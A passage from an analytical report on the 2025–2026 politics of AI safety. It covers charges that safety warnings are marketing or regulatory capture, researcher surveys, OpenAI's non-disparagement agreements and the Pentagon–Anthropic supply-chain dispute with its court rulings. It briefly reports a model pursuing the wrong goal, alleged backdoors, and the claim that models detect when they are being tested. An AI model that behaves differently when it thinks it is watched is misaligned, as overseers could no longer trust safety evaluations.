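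Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, soon joined in, complaining of an "AI safety industrial complex" and saying that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about its lost influence. Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025) reports that Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys." Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "dirty tricks" against Trump. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him as adding that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulations through Democratic states. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman.

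The word "woke" had little to do with SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had backed and Newsom had signed weeks earlier. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and doesn't regulate a model's political opinions. The label fits Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by automated systems somewhat better. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which would have blocked Colorado's law along with California's. But the Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, so Anthropic can hardly have been "principally responsible" for its defeat.

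Amodei (2025) responded on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, without naming Sacks. He said SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption to protect start-ups. He preferred a single federal standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. On political bias, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an earlier Claude model less biased than most major competitors.

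These points answered specific accusations with facts that readers could check. Much of the rest of the statement was about Anthropic's political alignment. Amodei agreed with Vance, said Anthropic had praised Trump's AI plan, pointed to former Trump officials on its advisory council, and listed its work for the government, including a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. He did not return to any of Clark's examples, and within eight days the argument had shifted from whether companies can control their models to whose side Anthropic was on.

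Nearly everyone in the exchange had money at stake. 404 Media thought the accusation of regulatory capture would have been more compelling from people other than Sacks and Musk, who had found "a much better way" to shape regulation in their own favour by working for the president. This conflict of interest is a fair reason to distrust Sacks's judgment of Anthropic's motives, though it doesn't prove him wrong.

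Sacks denied that he was targeting the company and noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. The accusation therefore had no obvious effect on federal purchasing at first. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei met administration officials and senators in December to try to repair relations. But a much more serious dispute with the Pentagon followed in 2026.

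### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks widened the accusation from one company to a network of donors. He wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. His evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strictly regulating advanced AI or halting its development. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that she traced much of the groups' money to four donors: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried. She put their combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion, and named Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest source.

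The funding claim is largely right. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports commitments totaling more than half a billion dollars for 2024 and 2025 alone, so the larger total is easy to believe.

It is harder to show that the grants funded a coordinated campaign. Weiss-Blatt describes the network as "top down" rather than grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that it was "more fragmented and less sinister" than that. A list of grants does not show who gave instructions, and some of the recipients are university laboratories doing technical research. The donors also disagree with one another's allies. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin attacked the idea, defended by other prominent supporters of AI safety, that careful companies should race to build powerful AI before careless ones do. Open Philanthropy also gave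 OpenAI a grant in 2017, which does not fit well with a campaign to turn the public against AI.

Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But the two countries also differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could produce such a gap. To support Sacks's explanation, a study would have to show that Americans who encountered the funded groups became more distrustful of AI than similar Americans who didn't. Adelstein objected that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concern. He offered no survey, but if he is right, the donors persuaded few people to share that concern.

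None of these records is evidence for or against the claim that a model might escape human control, because a claim can be true even if a rich donor pays a hundred groups to repeat it.

### Danger as advertising

In its simplest form, the commercial-motive charge is that a warning about AI is a boast about the product. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is influential among effective altruists, sums up the cynics' reasoning as the claim that an AI system clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to handle a company's paperwork. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects this reasoning, but Clark's essay shows why people find it plausible. Clark told his audience that Sonnet 4.5 was "excellent at coding", and a few lines later that he was sure it was "coming to life".

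The financial incentive has grown since then. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to go public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). Investors who believe a company is close to building superhuman AI may pay more for its shares, even if the prospect alarms them.

This theory explains some warnings better than others. A company gains from saying that its model is powerful, but most customers don't want a product that ignores their instructions. Clark's boat is a poor advertisement because it depicts a system that pursues the wrong goal and that users can't rely on to finish the job. A company can avoid this problem by presenting AI in general as dangerous and itself as the careful supplier. Amodei did something close to this when he said in his statement that Anthropic's annualised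 revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months while the company deployed AI "thoughtfully and responsibly".

People in the industry have also complained that the warnings hurt business. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 a critic named Baker, whom Amodei classed among Silicon Valley's libertarians, worried that Amodei's negativity was making things harder for AI companies and asked him to present a more positive image. Both complaints could be right if the warnings impress corporate buyers and investors but frighten voters. Nobody in these exchanges produced sales figures or customer surveys to show which effect was larger, so the hype charge remains a plausible guess about some of the companies' language.

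### Distraction from present harms

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics also accuse effective altruists of distracting from AI's present harms. A company has a more obvious motive to do so, because it can lose money now in a lawsuit over a biased hiring tool but not from a conference about extinction.

Experiments have so far found little evidence that extinction headlines make readers less worried about immediate harms, but a company might still try to distract people and fail. Clark's essay gives little support to the claim that Anthropic was trying to do this. He said experts should talk less about specific dangers, such as self-improving AI and bioweapons, and listen more to what worries the public. His list of things to demand from companies began with employment and child safety. A sceptic could reply that he offered only data, which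 costs a company less than compensation or a ban.

The journalist Judd Legum made a stronger version of the argument after Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), he called the proposed remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own work. On this view, talk of safety distracts people from the company's failure to act on it. Outsiders can check this criticism of Anthropic's conduct against what the company builds and when. The criticism gives no reason to doubt the danger, and the failure would be worse if the danger were real.

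### Rules that favour a large firm

Regulatory capture has the best historical support of the three versions. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. The board was supposed to protect passengers, but it benefited the airlines that already held routes.

Costly rules can help a large firm even if no official favours it. Suppose, for illustration, that the lawyers, tests and paperwork for a new AI law cost every developer $5 million a year. Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of the revenue Amodei reported in October 2025. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter of it, and might give up or sell itself to a larger company. Anthropic would also have an advantage if the law required something it already did. It first published its own safety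 protocol in 2023, before SB 53 required one.

The exemption in SB 53 removes most of this effect. A start-up with $20 million in revenue pays nothing under the law, and the same $5 million would be at most 1% of revenue for any company the law covers. Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back the bill, but OpenAI and Google could easily afford to comply. Large companies keep some advantage, because other states could pass laws without such an exemption, and a growing company must prepare before it reaches the threshold. But a company trying to drive start-ups out of business would not normally ask legislators to exempt them.

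Alexander has argued that safety rules would add at most 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, according to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a response to his essay. If he is right, such rules would hardly deter a company that can already afford to train a leading model. But the estimate leaves out the possibility that regulators could also have the power to refuse permission, which made the aviation board so useful to established airlines.

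In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the bill "a bad joke" because he thought it would constrain Anthropic too little. Sacks, by contrast, had accused the company of seeking rules heavy enough to hurt competitors. A firm could profit from either light or heavy rules, but critics need to say which kind a bill contains before they cite it as proof of regulatory capture.

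The concern has supporters outside the White House. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argued from the left that Trump was foolish to reject regulation, but that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Reason's libertarian critique, *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), argued that fear of superintelligence was leading to decisions that made AI "less transparent and more consolidated". Amodei answered in August 2026 that Silicon Valley libertarians see regulatory capture in all regulation, while people elsewhere see a limit on corporate power, and that both views are too simple. He is probably right about regulation in general, but that doesn't settle who would gain from a particular bill, which depends on its costs, its exemptions and who would enforce it.

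### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander considers all three stories "clearly false". He argues that experts with no company affiliation are just as concerned, that company leaders held these views before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander has ties to the debate himself, since he worked on the widely read forecast *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees he cites.

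His main evidence for the claim about unaffiliated experts is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The survey belongs to a series led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group with links to the AI safety community. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous round, from late 2023, in which 2,778 researchers were asked about extinction in several ways. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance. The median answer was 5% for most versions and 10% for one.

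Only 15% of those invited responded to the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to do so. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of people who started the survey finished it, and respondents from both industry and universities gave a median of at least 5%. People who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. A salary from an AI company or long involvement in effective altruism can't easily explain their answer.

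But the people least exposed to the safety community's arguments have also thought least about the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that many highly skilled machine learning researchers had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Their answers are independent of the movement but may not rest on much analysis.

The estimates also depend on wording in ways they shouldn't. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers about extinction from AI advances of any kind, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group about extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI, and the median was 10%, even though the second event is only one way the first could happen and so cannot be more likely. The researchers surveyed also forecast technical progress poorly. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 27 years to solve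 a famous mathematical problem such as the Millennium Prize problems, but AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of them, in 2026. That error is a reason not to treat 5% or 10% as a measurement, though it doesn't mean that they also underestimated the risk of extinction.

The survey refutes the idea that only people with something to sell take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show agreement across the profession. In the 2023 round, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, and slightly more respondents preferred faster progress than slower. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing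 or stopping work on the most advanced systems, though the two surveys asked different questions. Some unaffiliated experts also reject the whole outlook behind the warnings. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Alexander's most famous examples support his point less clearly than he suggests. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, began campaigning about the danger of AI in 2023. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but he also notes that Hinton had to quit Google to do it. The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his financial interest should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason.

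The second reason is stronger, at least for Amodei. Alexander found a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about AI risk that Amodei joined when he had no job in the technology industry. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said he feared a race in which companies neglected safety and hoped they could learn to cooperate. Both predate Claude, so he did not invent these views to sell it. Altman's record is less conclusive. In a 2015 blog post quoted by Platformer, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity," but he was already a technology investor and co-founded OpenAI the same year.

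Amodei's early belief in AI risk counters the accusation of cynicism, but the document that shows it also supports a different criticism. His fellow participants in 2013 included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will destroy humanity, and a critic could argue that such people talked one another into an outlandish idea. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the warnings are "not just marketing hype" and that the people giving them are sincere. He still doesn't believe the warnings, and points out that nearly the whole AI safety community belongs to the rationalist movement, a close relative of effective altruism.

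The argument that a plot would be too foolish to attempt is the weakest of the three. The warnings did hurt Anthropic. Clark's essay helped start a public fight with an administration that was also Anthropic's customer, and Amodei spent weeks trying to contain the damage. But companies often take risks that bring some losses and larger gains, and Anthropic's revenue grew sevenfold in the nine months before the fight. Businesses also adopt bad strategies because they believe they will work. The argument makes a deliberate plot less likely but does not come close to ruling it out.

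### Sincere belief and commercial advantage

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", based on his long experience of judging corporate claims. Together with Amodei's statements from 2013 and 2017, his judgement is enough to reject the theory that Anthropic made up the danger for profit. Profit may still influence which dangers the company emphasises, when it speaks or which laws it supports.

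In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) prefers a global pause but wants a fallback plan in case governments can't agree on one. Under that plan, companies that take safety seriously should be as far ahead of the others as possible, so that they can use their lead to make advanced AI safe before a careless competitor catches up. Someone who believes this has a safety reason to want Anthropic to raise more money, hire the best researchers and release better models than its rivals, all of which a person who cared only about profit would also want.

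The company's ordinary commercial decisions therefore reveal very little about whether its leaders are sincere, and even sincere leaders can make decisions that aren't good for anyone else. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried and calls the company hypocritical for that reason, because its example makes building dangerous AI look acceptable. Sincere people can also persuade themselves that whatever keeps them ahead is good for humanity. Decisions are most informative when safety and profit conflict. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, which would be an example, although he doesn't say how much in his statement.

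### What OpenAI employees risked in 2024

OpenAI asked employees who left in 2024 to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He stood to lose shares worth $2 million, according to Alexander. After journalists published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take away former employees' vested shares, and it released most of those employees from the restriction.

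Kokotajlo's refusal was a costly signal. Someone who didn't believe the warnings would have risked $2 million only if he expected to gain more by speaking, perhaps through fame or a better job, while someone who thought humanity was in danger might value the freedom to speak more than the money. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that 30% of sincerely worried employees would refuse to sign, but only 3% of the others would. An observer who had thought Kokotajlo equally likely to be sincere or insincere should then become 91% confident that he was sincere. OpenAI's backing down doesn't weaken the signal, because he decided when he still expected to lose the shares.

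Giving up the money is evidence that Kokotajlo was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. He gives about an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone, and he would have given up the money just as readily if he had reached that figure by mistake. He could speak from direct experience about how OpenAI treated safety work. Working there also gave him useful information for his extinction estimate, but the estimate was still a forecast of something he could not observe. An employee with a grudge may also give up a lot of money to criticise a former employer.

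His sacrifice also doesn't make anyone who kept their shares more credible. Alexander cites the people who resigned as proof that alarm about AI isn't a corporate plot, and they are good evidence that people can be alarmed without being paid by an AI company. But Altman and Amodei did not give up their companies to issue their warnings. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, is an intermediate case. He resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. He may have thought Anthropic was the best place to continue his research, but a critic could point out that his complaint helped his next employer.

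The agreements make other employees' silence hard to interpret. Someone who signed and said nothing may have thought OpenAI was safe, or may have needed the money. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. If companies comply, criticism will become more common and the public will learn more about what happens inside the companies. Critics will also give up less by speaking, so audiences will have to rely more on their evidence.

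## The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic risked its business with the US government by refusing the Pentagon's terms, much as Kokotajlo had risked his shares in 2024 by refusing OpenAI's. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said he would designate it a risk to national security.

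### Two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes their relationship with Anthropic as good until the last weeks of the dispute. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months, cleared it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already ruled out the two uses, and no official had called those terms a security risk.

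In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped all but two. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

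Anthropic had a different reason for each exception, and neither was about AI escaping human control. Its objection to autonomous weapons was a claim about technical risk. *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that current models weren't reliable enough, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. Tests could help assess that claim, for example by measuring how often a model picks the wrong target. The objection to surveillance was mainly about rights. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. No test of a model can show how much surveillance a democracy should permit.

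The Pentagon had also taken a position on reliability. In its January strategy, it wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Pentagon was judging which risk to accept there, not claiming that the models were reliable.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He still gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that Anthropic was both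 a danger to the military and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### What officials called Anthropic

Hegseth was already describing limits on AI in political terms before the talks failed. In his January order, he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". In a speech that month at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, he said that "Department of War AI will not be woke", as Angelo (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*. "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

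Trump posted at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed. He called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", said their "selfishness" was putting American lives at risk, and ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and said it had "cloaked" itself in the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", which he also called "defective altruism". He said the military would move to a "more patriotic service". The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, said it rejected "attempts to politicize" national security work.

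The posts combined the EA label with culture-war framing and a charge of disloyalty. They barely mentioned the commercial motive that Sacks had alleged in October 2025, perhaps because it is hard to call a company greedy for turning down a customer. Neither post argued that Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. Three days earlier, Hegseth had called the same concerns understandable, so his post is poor evidence of what he thought of them. Effective altruism also explains little here, since many people who have never heard of it object to mass surveillance.

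In an internal message written within hours of the posts, Amodei also described the dispute as political, saying the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. He called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about their new agreement "just straight up lies". After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views (Amodei, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026).

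Democratic politicians quickly sided with Anthropic. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, called the two limits "commonsense policies" in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). Outside Congress the division was less partisan. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists court briefs for Anthropic from the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians and retired senior officers, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union. It lists one brief for the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

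### What the designation does

Hegseth used two laws. Congress passed the older one, section 3252, because it feared attacks on military computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Pentagon instructions from 2012 named foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries. The secretary can bar a company that poses this risk from supplying national security systems, either directly or through another contractor. The other law, from 2018, has a broader definition. According to CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*, no American company had publicly been designated a supply chain risk before.

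Hegseth's post went much further than either designation. It barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower, and Amodei told customers that it covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts. More than a hundred business customers still contacted Anthropic with doubts. The company estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

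Anthropic therefore knew when it refused that the decision could be expensive. The $200 million agreement was a small loss, since over two years it came to $100 million a year, less than 2% of the annualised revenue Amodei had reported in October, but the threatened designation could cost far more. The company may have hoped for good publicity in return, and Michael accused it of using the talks for its "own public relations". The refusal is still good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about the two limits, but, as with Kokotajlo, it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic was right.

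### Who decides how the military uses AI

The Pentagon had a serious argument that did not depend on any of the labels, which was that voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but can't remove Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that "military authority and operational control" belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

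Michael also gave practical reasons. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would not want to depend on reaching a supplier by phone. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports in the court record linked the episode to the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

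The worry was greater because the Pentagon had no ready substitute, so a refusal by Anthropic would work much like a veto. Michael later admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

Amodei agreed that private companies should not make military decisions. He replied that Anthropic was limiting only what its own product could do, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That is a good answer as long as other suppliers will do the work. If every leading company adopted the same two limits, together they would be setting military policy. But Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, so the Pentagon could enforce its principle by buying from one of them. That principle is a good reason to end a contract with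 Anthropic, but it is not evidence that Anthropic would sabotage the military's systems.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and also in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which is the only court that can hear challenges under the 2018 law. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the older law. On 27 August she ruled that the measures were "illegal and baseless".

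Lin examined the technical claims behind the designation. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned of hidden "backdoors" and said Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but didn't explain how. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings people can't readily inspect.

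Without the backdoor claim, the government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had distrusted the company for criticising them in public. Michael had complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk before the dispute reached the newspapers. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a possible contract that "we are very close here". By April, according to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech, that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, and that Hegseth had misapplied section 3252. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

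The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to pause the designation under the 2018 law, citing an active military conflict and the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September it upheld that designation two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever that person's intentions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

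The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law's narrower definition, as Bot Mutiny notes. The rulings do disagree about motive. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority is right that years of safety advocacy had brought no such punishment. But the same two limits had not brought it either, so they don't explain why officials began to treat an unwanted supplier as a potential saboteur. The public quarrel explains that better, and Michael's memo lists it among his reasons.

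Judges appointed by different presidents reached different results, which may encourage people to see the rulings as partisan. The Washington Times (2026) identified Lin as a Biden appointee, and Trump had appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit majority. But a Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

The case against Anthropic relied on a point that safety researchers often make, that AI models are unpredictable, though neither court had to decide whether Claude was fit to control a weapon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The models that replaced Claude are also unpredictable, and that is a reason to keep any company's model out of autonomous weapons.

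Hegseth responded to the September ruling by posting "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably grant it. The government had appealed Lin's March order, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

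The military was switching to other companies' models before the courts had settled the dispute. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of its classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Users of Maven, a military intelligence system run by the contractor Palantir, were working with models from OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Michael said these users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", though he was not a neutral judge. Even if Anthropic wins on appeal, the Pentagon doesn't have to buy from it again.

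### The March poll

*The Economist* and the polling firm YouGov surveyed Americans from 6 to 9 March, starting a week after Trump's post. They asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, or whether the military should be able to use the tools any way it wants.

| Group | Companies may restrict | Military may use as it wants | Net support for companies |
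|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 44% | 25% | +19 |
| Democrats | 64% | 10% | +54 |
| Republicans | 24% | 47% | −23 |
| Expect AI to affect society mostly or entirely well | 40% | 45% | −5 |
| Expect AI to affect society mostly or entirely badly | 52% | 18% | +34 |

Anthropic's position was more popular than the Pentagon's, although 44% is well short of the "vast majorities" that Coons claimed for the two limits. His claim was also slightly different, because a person could oppose autonomous weapons and still think that Congress, not a company, should ban them. The wording may have reduced support for the military, because "any way it wants" is broader than the lawful uses the Pentagon had asked for.

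Democrats favoured the companies by 54 points and Republicans favoured the military by 23, a gap of 77 points. The gap between people who expected AI to do harm and people who expected it to do good was 39 points. Party therefore predicted people's answers much better than general worry about AI did. The two overlap somewhat, since liberals are less likely than conservatives to expect good effects, and YouGov did not publish figures that would separate the two effects.

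Trump's attack may have turned Republicans against Anthropic, but people may instead have answered according to what they thought of the president and the armed forces. A Republican who trusts both might side with the Pentagon against any supplier, and a Democrat who distrusts Trump might welcome any limit on his Pentagon, even if neither had heard anyone call Anthropic "woke". Some Republicans may also have been persuaded by the argument that elected leaders should decide. YouGov did not break the answers down by opinion of Trump or the military, and it gave no figures from before the dispute, so its results fit all of these explanations.

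A better test would compare Republicans who approve of Trump with those who don't, or ask the same question about a company Trump had praised. If Republicans let that company set limits, Trump's attitude would explain their answers better than any principle about the military. If they refused that company too, the labels would matter less.

The poll also had no questions about whether AI might escape human control or whether people trusted Anthropic. But by March, anyone following the news could have heard a Republican president call Anthropic "radical left" and a Democratic senator defend it. Republicans who knew little else about the company now had a political reason to doubt its next warning. Officials gave them more reasons in September, when they brought up effective altruism again.

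## A resignation and the campaign against effective altruism, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), his posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. Within a week the Pentagon was attacking effective altruism by name.

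### What Coxon claimed and what he gave up

Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He also forecast that superhuman systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and gain real power.

He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone to build such systems. The day after resigning, he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race may "skip steps in the oversight process". The word "whistleblower" fits him only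 loosely, because he objected to the race itself and did not report misconduct he had witnessed.

Coxon made one technical claim that others can check. He said that models can detect when they are being tested, and that this is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Jack Clark had reported signs of this in an Anthropic model a year earlier. Evaluators can look for it by comparing a model's behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in what looks like ordinary work. If Coxon is right, good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence that a model will behave well afterwards.

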